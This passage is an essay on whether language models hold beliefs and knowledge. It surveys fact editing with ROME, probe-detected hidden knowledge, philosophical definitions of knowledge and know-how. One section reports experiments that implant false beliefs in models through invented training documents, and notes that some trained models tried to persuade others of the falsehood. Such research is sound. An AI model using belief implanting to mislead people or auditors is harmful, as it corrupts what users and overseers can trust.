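Earlier experiments suggest why coherence might lag behind. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that the probe's reading of a statement often changed when they put other sentences before it, even if those sentences had no bearing on its truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite a 2023 experiment by Marks and Tegmark, in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Either effect would make a probe give different readings for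 sentences that should be true or false together.

A representation that met all four conditions would let an auditor check whether the model believes any given statement by showing it that statement. This check wouldn't show that the model had stored the statement, just as a teacher can mark an answer wrong without having thought of it before. To find out whether a model stores its facts separately, researchers need experiments that change them.

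### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Berlin

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method to find which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. To trace how a model recalls the location of the Eiffel Tower, for example, researchers run the model three times.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher enters "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and saves every activation. The model gives "Paris" a high probability.
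2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher enters the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". The probability of "Paris" drops.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher keeps the noise but puts back the saved activations for one token at one layer, and lets the model finish. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, those activations carried information that the answer depends on.

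The researcher repeats the third run for every token at every layer. Meng and colleagues did this with 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15 for the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example) recovered 8.7 points. Such a large effect so early in the sentence surprised the researchers.

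Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Restoring the feed-forward modules' output at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward modules work like a lookup table. In their account, the activation pattern for "Eiffel Tower" serves as the key, the module returns a value that encodes what the model has learned about the tower, and attention later carries this value to the end of the prompt.

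If that is right, changing the table should change a fact. Rank-one model editing, or ROME, is a three-step attempt to do this. Suppose someone wants the model to place the tower in Berlin.

1. **Find the key.** They run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", and average the activations inside the chosen module at the last token. Call the result *k*.
2. **Find the new value.** They search for an output, *v*, that makes the model continue the original prompt with "Berlin" but hardly affects how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".
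3. **Rewrite the weights.** The module multiplies *k* by a grid of weights, *W*, to get its present output, *Wk*. They replace *W* with a new grid, *W′*, for which *W′k* = *v*.

The new grid is *W′* = *W* + *ur*, where *u* is a column of numbers and *r* is a row. The product of one column and one row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. If *u* = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*rk*), then *W′k* = *Wk* + *u*(*rk*) = *v*, as required. The output for any other subject's key, *x*, changes by *u*(*rx*). ROME keeps this change small by choosing *r* based on statistics of the keys that Wikipedia text produces.

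In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues also found that the edits carried over to other wordings and left facts about other subjects largely unchanged. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin says that someone walking to the tower will pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding takes such results as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires a common mechanism. The edit shows that a model can have such a mechanism for the tower's location, but it may have created the mechanism rather than revealed one that training had already built.

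### What the edits leave unchanged

A ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin takes its key from the words "Eiffel Tower". The question "Which famous tower stands in Berlin?" doesn't contain those words, so it is unlikely to produce the key, and the model may still name the Eiffel Tower when asked about Paris. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested this with a purpose-built benchmark and found that most editing methods did very badly in the reverse direction.

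The problem has persisted through several changes of method. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) connects it to how a model represents relations, and finds that models with a suitable internal structure can reverse facts and be edited consistently. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Even in these models, an edit made through one key can still fail to change the answer to the reversed question. The paper's remedy is to compute keys from both ends of the statement and install both.

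Editing a fact in a model can also fail to change its answers about what follows from that fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant more complicated falsehoods with AlphaEdit, a recent editing method. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a falsehood but left the model's other answers unchanged.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the lookup table view. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried editing each fact at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored well away from the layers that editing methods normally change. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most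 other layers the tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME still worked, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. One explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough signal for "Berlin" can outweigh the one for "Paris" at whichever layer it is added. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

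Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and requiring the edit to restore the right answer. Tracing results now predicted editing success to some extent, but ignoring them and always editing an early or middle layer still worked better. So causal tracing reveals something about how a model recalls a fact, but a successful edit at some layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

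Someone with access to the weights can sometimes detect the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one change leaves a pattern they can use to identify the edited layer, and that they can infer from the altered weights what kind of fact the editor changed. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts weights throughout the model, so a fact learned that way is unlikely to leave such a clear pattern.

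### Right answers that a model never gives

A probe can also suggest that a model encodes a fact it doesn't output, which Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge. Their probe picked out right answers that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Here is how three methods scored some of Gemma 2 9B's answers.

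| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (counted as right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The probe ranks both right answers first, so the model has perfect knowledge of this fact by Gekhman and colleagues' definition. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5. An auditor who looked only at that score would conclude that the model treats the answer as false. The definition only requires right answers to rank above wrong ones, and a model can rank them that way without representing them as true.

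The result could be an artefact of the probe, but it is unlikely that the probe had merely learned to favour what the model tends to say. The researchers trained it on right answers that the model had given as its first choice and wrong answers that came from more random sampling, so a probe that had learned this preference would have put "Volvo Buses" near the bottom. Luck is harder to rule out in a single case. If there are 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking puts the right one on top about 2% of the time. On a stricter count, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 0.01, perfect but unspoken knowledge occurred in 7.2% of questions.

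Using the probe to draw on hidden knowledge made the three models somewhat more accurate. They answered 21.2% of questions correctly with their first choice, and 23.7% when the probe picked from 1,000 sampled answers. The figure would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, so the probe could recognise many right answers that were missing from the samples.

Some of this knowledge could still be detected from outside. For every model and type of question, asking the model whether a proposed answer was true distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its probability of producing the answer did. A dispositionalist can count the way a model judges proposed answers as a disposition too. An auditor who also offers answers for the model to check will find some of what open questions alone would miss.

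### Implanting false beliefs

Slocum and colleagues gave models false beliefs and measured how deeply the models held them. They implanted 24 falsehoods, usually in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from the plausible (in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies) to the absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square). They compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation and with further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the falsehood were true.

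Researchers defined a deep belief as one that affects a model's answers to related questions, survives scrutiny, and has internal representations that resemble those of genuine knowledge. To test the first property, they trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test the second, they told models that their training had included a falsehood and asked them to answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns.

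Instructions and invented documents both changed the models' answers to related questions. When challenged, models that had only received an instruction often gave up the falsehood, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. Longer reasoning made little difference. One model, reasoning at length about cakes, noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. These results exclude responses too ambiguous to classify, so they may overstate how decided the models were.

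Models took on the most absurd falsehoods only superficially. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no single answer to whether this model believes the law, and a dispositionalist would call it an in-between case.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge. Whether the falsehoods had been implanted through instructions or documents, the probe mostly classified them as true and the facts they replaced as false. This is a problem for using such a probe to identify beliefs, because the models that had received only an instruction stopped asserting the same falsehoods under pressure. The probe may have been detecting what was true according to the conversation rather than what the model would keep asserting.

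They then ran a harder test on a smaller model. They trained probes using implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and facts they hadn't implanted, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed those about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about recent events before it. The successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes identified. Slocum and colleagues found that the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might pick up on that. The misses are also weaker evidence that implanting changed the model's beliefs than they seem, since the model already found many of the later events plausible before anyone implanted them.

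Genuine knowledge can also be fragile. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that a model can get facts wrong when the prompt contains mildly distracting material, even if it otherwise states them with perfect consistency. This happens less when the model also answers questions about related facts coherently. An implanted belief that doesn't hold up under pressure may therefore still resemble some of what the model learned through ordinary training.

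### Different lists from inside and outside

Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network with shared weights has no separate item for each proposition. The editing experiments count against the strongest form of that claim, since researchers can change what a model says about the Eiffel Tower without changing most of its other answers. But the edited items don't look much like propositions. The key is a name, and the value encodes several things about whatever has that name. The arrangement is more like a card index, where a new entry on the Eiffel Tower's card doesn't automatically add one to Berlin's. Implanted beliefs are even less like separate propositions. They were trained in as whole stories with causes and consequences, and when the training included no ordinary web text, models brought them up in reply to unrelated questions.

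ROME and the experiments with invented documents show that researchers can add a fact to a model, but not that the model holds the facts it learned in ordinary training in the same form. Causal tracing examines those facts, but it identifies activations that matter for one prompt, and its results don't reliably show which weights to change. The tracing and editing results also come mostly from very small models that are now several years old. The case that a model's beliefs are separate items is therefore reasonable for simple facts about named things, but weak for most other beliefs.

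A list of beliefs compiled from a model's answers and one compiled from its activations would each lack entries found in the other. "Volvo Buses makes the B58" would appear only on the list from activations. The false law of gravity would appear on a list drawn from answers to physics problems, but a probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods might well rule it out. The list from answers could also contradict itself, since an edited model would say the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin but might still name it as the most famous tower in Paris.

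Which list matters depends on who will have access to the model. Suppose a hospital finds that its model never states a certain patient's diagnosis in 1,000 attempts, but a probe ranks the right diagnosis first. Patients who can only type questions are unlikely to learn it by asking outright, though the hospital should also test what the model says when they suggest a diagnosis and ask whether it is right. If the hospital publishes the weights, anyone can train the same probe and run it on a list of common illnesses.

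## When does a model know something, as opposed to merely believing it?

A probe might rank the right diagnosis first for a hospital patient only because the illness is common. The model would then be right without having learned anything from the patient's records. Most philosophers would say the model doesn't know the diagnosis, but they disagree about what is missing.

### Five definitions and their tests

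*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for a language model to know something. Most of the definitions build on belief, which the paper defines as high confidence in a proposition relative to its rivals, for example, that Berlin rather than Hamburg is the capital of Germany.

1. **Coherent true belief.** The proposition is true, the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and the model believes nothing that contradicts it. A tester asks about the proposition and its consequences. The definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who held that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because a guess isn't a belief.
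2. **Justified true belief.** This is the textbook analysis applied to a model. A tester asks for the model's reasoning and checks each step, or traces the answer to training text that states the fact.
3. **Knowledge as basic.** Timothy Williamson holds that nobody can define knowledge in terms of belief and justification. Fierro and colleagues translate this into a requirement that the proposition be in the model's "knowledge bank", a store from which someone could extract what the model knows.
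4. **Intellectual virtue.** Linda Zagzebski holds that a person knows something if they reach the truth because they think as a good thinker would. A tester looks for signs that the model relies on sources it treats as reliable, perhaps with a probe that separates reliable training text from unreliable.
5. **Predictive success.** The model believes the proposition, and the belief leads to correct predictions about related matters. The test is like the first one, but covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors. The idea comes from J. L. Austin.

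The paper tests three of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model doesn't know that they are by the first definition. It does know by the second, because it gave a correct explanation when asked to reason step by step. It also knows by the fifth, because the rule about eggs holds for nearly all mammals.

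The first verdict seems harsh. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", and the same model described monotremes as mammals that lay eggs in its step-by-step explanation. A better question would have been whether any mammals lay eggs. The definition is also too strict for anyone to meet. In standard logic, every mathematical truth follows from any proposition, so a zoologist would have to believe every theorem of mathematics to know that platypuses are mammals. In practice, a tester can only sample the more obvious consequences, which makes the first definition much like the fifth.

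The test for justification has the opposite fault, because a model can write a sound explanation that played no part in its answer. Chalmers cites evidence that models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) instead varies the evidence in the prompt. Models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true and relevant, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, although an irrelevant fact is no reason to doubt a well-grounded belief.

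### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated a short statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
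|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The figures for the third definition may be a poor measure of support for Williamson's view, which is hard to convey in a short statement. The statement of the first definition left out the coherence requirement, so people were in effect rating plain true belief.

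Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot know things. But 54% of philosophers said that the language models of the time had no knowledge and 11% said that they had some, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. Asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, while 55% of computer scientists said yes and 21% said no.

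Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they hold slightly different definitions. That can only be part of the explanation, since most respondents in both groups accepted the virtue definition and both groups leaned towards justification. The groups may also disagree about whether models meet those definitions. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the respondents were volunteers recruited largely through mailing lists and the models they judged are now old.

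### A right answer by a faulty route

A model can be right by luck, like the travellers who found water where they had seen a mirage and the people in Gettier's own cases. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten attempts. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, given its training text, a method that works for common phrases but fails for rarer ones.

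Suppose that they are right about the method, and that the model, when asked to explain its answer about the ball, correctly writes that a flat surface supports a ball better than a curved surface supports a box. The model then has a true belief and a good explanation, but it did not use that explanation to reach its answer.

| Definition | Does the model know that the ball on the box is easier? |
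|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | No, because its answer about spheres and cubes conflicts with this one |
| Justified true belief | Yes if a sound explanation is enough, no if the explanation must be the model's actual reason |
| Knowledge as basic | Yes if the "knowledge bank" contains whatever the model asserts, though Williamson need not agree |
| Intellectual virtue | No, because it was right about the ball only by a fortunate match between phrases and physics |
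| Predictive success | Yes for a toy shop whose customers say "ball" and "box", no for a physics teacher |

The first definition matches intuition, but for a questionable reason. It rules out knowledge because the model gives a conflicting answer, so a model that used the same faulty method but happened to get spheres and cubes right as well would count as knowing.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats right actions that come with wrong explanations as luck, drawing on Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and merely succeeding. But a wrong explanation is weak evidence of luck. Most English speakers aren't guessing when they say that "big red bus" sounds better than "red big bus", even though they would explain the reason badly. A better test is to change the case and check whether the model still succeeds, as Yildirim and Paul did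 by replacing "ball" with "sphere".

### Reliable processes

Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give any reasons for it. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, deny that language models have knowledge in the traditional sense but acknowledge that reliabilism could allow machines to have knowledge.

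For a system trained on text, the process starts with people finding something out and writing it down, and continues through training to the model's answer. It is reliable where many careful writers agree, as they do about the capital of France, but not where writers repeat a myth or hardly mention the subject. A reliabilist would therefore say that a model knows some things and not others, even if it is equally confident about both. Training rewards the prediction of text instead of truth, but this doesn't matter as long as the predicted text is true often enough on the subject in question.

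It is hard to say which process produced a given answer. GPT-4 may have reached its answer about the ball by comparing phrases about familiar objects, which is fairly reliable, or by comparing phrases about objects in general, which is less reliable. Both descriptions are correct. Philosophers call this the generality problem. An auditor faces it too, because an error rate is measured over a class of questions, and someone has to choose that class.

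Simple versions of reliabilism also count some lucky beliefs as knowledge. Suppose a normally careful encyclopaedia confuses two bridges and gives the opening year of the wrong one, but both happened to open in 1932. A model that learned the year from this encyclopaedia is right only by coincidence, even though the process behind its answer is usually reliable.

### Williamson's alternative

Williamson thinks it was a mistake to look for an extra condition that would turn true belief into knowledge. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can define red as coloured plus some further feature, unless the feature is redness itself. In the same way, anyone who knows something believes it, but knowledge can't be defined as belief plus something else.

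Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge instead. For him, to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. Someone who believes the tree in front of them is a sequoia acts as they would if they knew it was one.

On this view, knowledge can still affect behaviour. In one of Williamson's examples, a burglar searches a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only inferred this from a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, he would have had a true belief but might have given up after looking there. People who know something tend to keep believing it when they discover that a related assumption was mistaken. GPT-4's answer about the ball changed after a mere change of vocabulary, so a follower of Williamson has a reason to doubt that it was knowledge.

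The idea of a knowledge bank leaves out most of this. If the bank contains everything a model asserts, GPT-4 "knew" that a cube balances more easily on a sphere, but Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood. Fierro and colleagues recommend other definitions. They also consider a more interesting version, in which a model stores its knowledge in a separate component, but they know of nobody who has found one. On Williamson's view, whether a state amounts to knowledge depends partly on the world outside the system, so his view gives no reason to expect such a component.

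### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge rather than giving a single verdict on whether models know things. One is instrumental knowledge, which a system has if it responds successfully to a suitably wide range of prompts, with answers that are relevant and mostly true. This ability comes partly from inferring what task a text presents, such as recognizing that "TL;DR" signals a summary should follow.

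Worldly knowledge, which they attribute to people, also requires a world model, an internal structure that matches the things it represents and the causal relations between them. A person who knows that a ball balances more easily on a box can picture the objects and the forces on them, and replacing "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube" makes no difference. Davies's tacit knowledge requires less, because the common cause behind the answers need not resemble the physical situation.

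How far a model's instrumental knowledge includes worldly knowledge is therefore an empirical question. The most encouraging case Yildirim and Paul report is a model trained on Othello. When researchers altered the board that their probes had found in its activations, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. But that model had more than a million training examples from one small game, in which every square has its own token. The evidence from ordinary language was weaker. One study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how language models arrange colours and how people perceive them, although colours are a simple subject that people write about constantly. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better, but thought that models would have only partial worldly knowledge in most realistic settings.

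They add that partial worldly knowledge is often good enough, because a detailed world model takes a lot of computation. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the system with less insight scores higher. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, and the other computes it from Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*². On a certain test the table is right 83% of the time and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only the formula gives an answer for times that aren't in the table. Somebody who equates understanding with performance will prefer the table, while somebody who cares about internal structure will prefer the formula.

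### Whether "know" is the wrong word

Some critics think we shouldn't credit language models with even instrumental knowledge. Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) describes Alice asking both Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check his answer by looking at a map or asking someone else. The bare language model inside the chatbot only calculates which words are likely to come next. It performs the same operation to complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon, a sentence about Frodo's return to the Shire, and "Twinkle, twinkle", and the difference between fact, fiction and nursery rhyme matters only to the people reading. Shanahan allows that the model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia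 does, but we don't think an encyclopaedia literally knows where Burundi is.

Shanahan's claim that a bare model's mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth now looks doubtful. Mendozza and Søgaard's experiments suggest that large models do distinguish true statements from false ones internally, and that the distinction affects what they write. Shanahan's other requirement, that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world, is more plausible. A bare model can't gather such evidence, but a larger system built around it may be able to. A coding agent that looks for a bug in one file, runs the tests and then turns to another file partly meets this requirement, at least for code. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the reading of the earlier paper as reductionist and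 explains that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as systems become more sophisticated.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply to Yildirim and Paul and allow less room for models to improve. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home, and that a language model is likewise a tool with no tasks of its own. They also deny that prediction can lead to causal understanding. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside or what would stop the sequence. People learn about causes by acting and seeing what happens.

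The example works because the observer sees only colours. A model's training text also contains reports of what people did and what happened next, including what happens to the light on the wall when somebody switches off the traffic light. Learning from such reports isn't the same as acting, but people learn much of what they know about causes this way, and we still say they know it. The comparison with a map also fits a model that answers one question at a time better than it fits an agent that makes changes and observes the results.

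Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that attributing knowledge in the traditional sense to a language model is a category mistake. They reason that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, so machines can't have justified true beliefs. They propose the term "knowledgeS", short for simulated knowledge, for what models produce. The argument is valid, but a dispositionalist or an interpretationist would reject the premise that machines have no mental states, and the paper offers little support for it beyond describing models as statistical systems.

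Chalmers avoids having to settle whether machines have minds by defining generalised propositional attitudes, which resemble beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. A thermostat may have no beliefs, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. These attitudes can still help to explain and predict what a system does, though they don't refute the sceptics. Chalmers thinks that several notions are similar to belief and that disputes over which one is *really* belief are partly verbal, but he leaves open a serious question about which systems have genuine mental states.

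Chalmers's proposal concerns attitudes such as belief, but much of the distinction between knowing and being right by luck also applies to it. A thermostat stuck at 60 degrees represents the temperature correctly only when the room happens to be at 60, while a working one does so because it responds to the temperature. We can see why the working one is better without deciding whether thermostats have minds. Reliability therefore makes sense for generalised attitudes, but Zagzebski's intellectual virtue is much harder to apply to something without a mind because it involves a motive.

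### From a list of beliefs to a list of knowledge

To turn a list of a model's beliefs into a list of what it knows, an auditor has to remove the false entries, which requires an independent way of finding out the truth. An entry that nobody can check may be knowledge, but the auditor can't certify it. The list will also go out of date, even if the model's weights and beliefs stay the same. If a prime minister resigns overnight, a model that knew yesterday who held the office no longer knows today.

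On most definitions, the auditor must then check where each remaining belief came from. A developer with the training data can look for text that states the fact, but finding it doesn't prove that the model learned the fact there. An outside auditor without the data has to rely on indirect tests, such as rewording a question or adding misleading evidence.

How much of this is necessary depends on the purpose. An auditor who fears that a model could help someone make a nerve agent may only need to check whether its instructions are accurate. Correct instructions are just as dangerous if the model arrived at them by a faulty process, or wrote them as part of a story without believing them.

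A hospital that wants to rely on a model for drug doses needs more than correct test answers, because it can test only a few of the questions that doctors will ask. If the model did well because the test used familiar phrases, its score is a poor predictor of how it will do when a doctor words the question differently. The hospital therefore has a practical reason to care whether the model was right by luck.

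When the hospital asks whether its model knows a patient's diagnosis, the source of the model's answer matters most. A correct answer is a breach of confidence if the model got it from the patient's records, but not if it inferred the answer from the patient's age and how common the illness is. The answer is correct either way, so the hospital can't tell which happened by checking accuracy. It could start by checking whether the model ranks the same illness just as highly for similar people whose records it never had.

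## Is knowing how to do something a different kind of knowledge, and do models have it?

A person can read a correct description of the front crawl, believe it, and still be unable to swim. This person knows facts about swimming (know-that) but doesn't know how to swim (know-how). Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. If it isn't, a complete list of the facts a model knows would also cover everything it knows how to do.

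### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, drew the distinction in a 1945 paper and developed it in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. He attacked the idea that acting intelligently means "to do a bit of theory and then to do a bit of practice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs his argument in several ways, one of which goes roughly like this.

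1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
2. Whoever does something intelligently uses their knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person must first consider that proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.

Ryle rejected intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition, because he thought it led to an infinite regress. Suppose a chess player makes a clever move. If intellectualism is true, the player used knowledge of some proposition, such as that knights belong near the centre. Ryle's argument also assumes that the player must consider a proposition before using it. But choosing to consider that principle rather than many others also takes know-how, so the player must first have considered a further proposition, and so on without end, and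 could never make the move.

Intellectualists keep the first premise and usually reject the third. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses their knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, but rarely thinks about that proposition. Ryle's defenders reply that people still have to select the right piece of knowledge and apply it to the situation, and can do this badly. Intellectualists answer that automatic mechanisms can do the selecting without being intelligent themselves, as Cath (2019) describes in *Knowing How*.

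Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, has also complained that Ryle was attacking a view nobody would hold. Kremer (2017) replies in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* that philosophers of the time, including G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, held something very like it. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't make the third premise any more plausible.

If a language model knows any facts, it seems to use them automatically, as intellectualists describe. It can complete "The capital of France is" without first considering whether to use what it knows about France. Even models that write out long passages of reasoning before they act, which looks more like theorizing first, produce each token of that reasoning automatically, so the regress stops there.

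Ryle had another argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll, that matters more for an inventory. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another proposition, that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More propositions of the same kind won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the conclusion. Some intellectualists reply that the student can't really have understood the word "if". Even so, the example suggests that a reader couldn't work out what a system can do with the propositions it accepts from a list of them alone.

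### Know-how as knowledge of a way

Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in a 2001 paper, partly on grammatical grounds. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question of where to find one. They argued that "Mary knows how to make pasta" works the same way, and she only needs to know one recipe. So, to a first approximation, knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way *w*, that *w* is a way to do it.

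This account is incomplete. A swimming instructor might point to someone in the pool and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows that this particular way of swimming is a way for them to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore added the condition that the person must know the proposition "under a practical mode of presentation". Without this condition, Sue, an example in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, might count as knowing how to ride a bicycle because she has read lots of books about it.

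A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick gives the example of John, who is looking in a mirror without realising it. John can believe that *that man's* trousers are on fire without believing that his own are. Both beliefs are about the same man, but only the belief about himself is likely to make him jump. Stanley and Williamson think that a beginner and an expert can likewise think of the same way of swimming under different modes of presentation.

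Critics such as John Koethe suspect that the added condition brings back the ability intellectualists wanted to avoid. If thinking of a way of swimming practically just means being able to swim that way, the ability explains everything without the proposition. Glick thinks this charge largely fails, but finds the idea of thinking practically too vague to solve the problem. Someone who has learned to use a hammer may be able to think of hammering as done "like this", in a way that an onlooker can't. But perhaps they can have that thought only because they already know how to hammer, whereas intellectualists need the thought to be part of the know-how itself.

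Carlotta Pavese has proposed a more definite account, modelled on computer programs, which break a task down into operations the machine can already perform. On Pavese's view, to think of a task practically is to represent it as a set of instructions, each of which one can carry out. This makes the idea much clearer, but it also means that anyone who knows how to do something can do it. Some intellectualists, including Stanley and Williamson in 2001, deny that know-how requires ability, so they can't accept this account. Those who can accept it agree with Ryle that know-how involves ability, and disagree only about whether know-how depends on knowing a proposition.

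There is some evidence that people store skills and facts separately. After surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing the outline of a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. Intellectualists reply that HM couldn't begin until someone had explained the task to him again, so he still relied on knowledge of facts. A conclusion about people doesn't automatically apply to language models, which store any skills and facts they have learned in a single set of weights.

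### Know-how as ability

The opposing view, which philosophers often attribute to Ryle, is that knowing how to do something is nothing more than being able to do it. One problem for this view is that some people seem to have know-how without the ability. A master pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but she still seems to know how. If an explosion destroyed all the sugar in the world, cooks would still know how to make Christmas pudding.

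Many philosophers answer such cases with Katherine Hawley's suggestion that know-how requires success only in relevant circumstances, usually normal ones. The pianist would succeed if she had arms. The suggestion works less well for Louis, a mathematician who knows how to find any digit of π. He can apply the method, but no human being could carry it far enough to find the digit in position 10<sup>46</sup>, so there are no normal circumstances in which he would succeed. One could include effort in the description of Louis's ability and say that he can find the digits he can reach with a certain amount of calculation.

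There are also cases of ability without know-how. People digest food reliably, but they don't know how to. In an example of Hawley's, Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to. She thinks he minds her smoking, but the way she taps the cigarette packet is actually what irritates him. Susie is able to annoy Joe but doesn't know how to. Most philosophers conclude that the ability involved in know-how has to be an ability to do the thing intentionally.

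Digestion has a close parallel in language models. A model's program performs billions of multiplications to produce a single token, but that is no reason to think the model knows how to multiply. The model may still give the wrong answer when a user asks it to multiply two large numbers.

### A logic of knowing how

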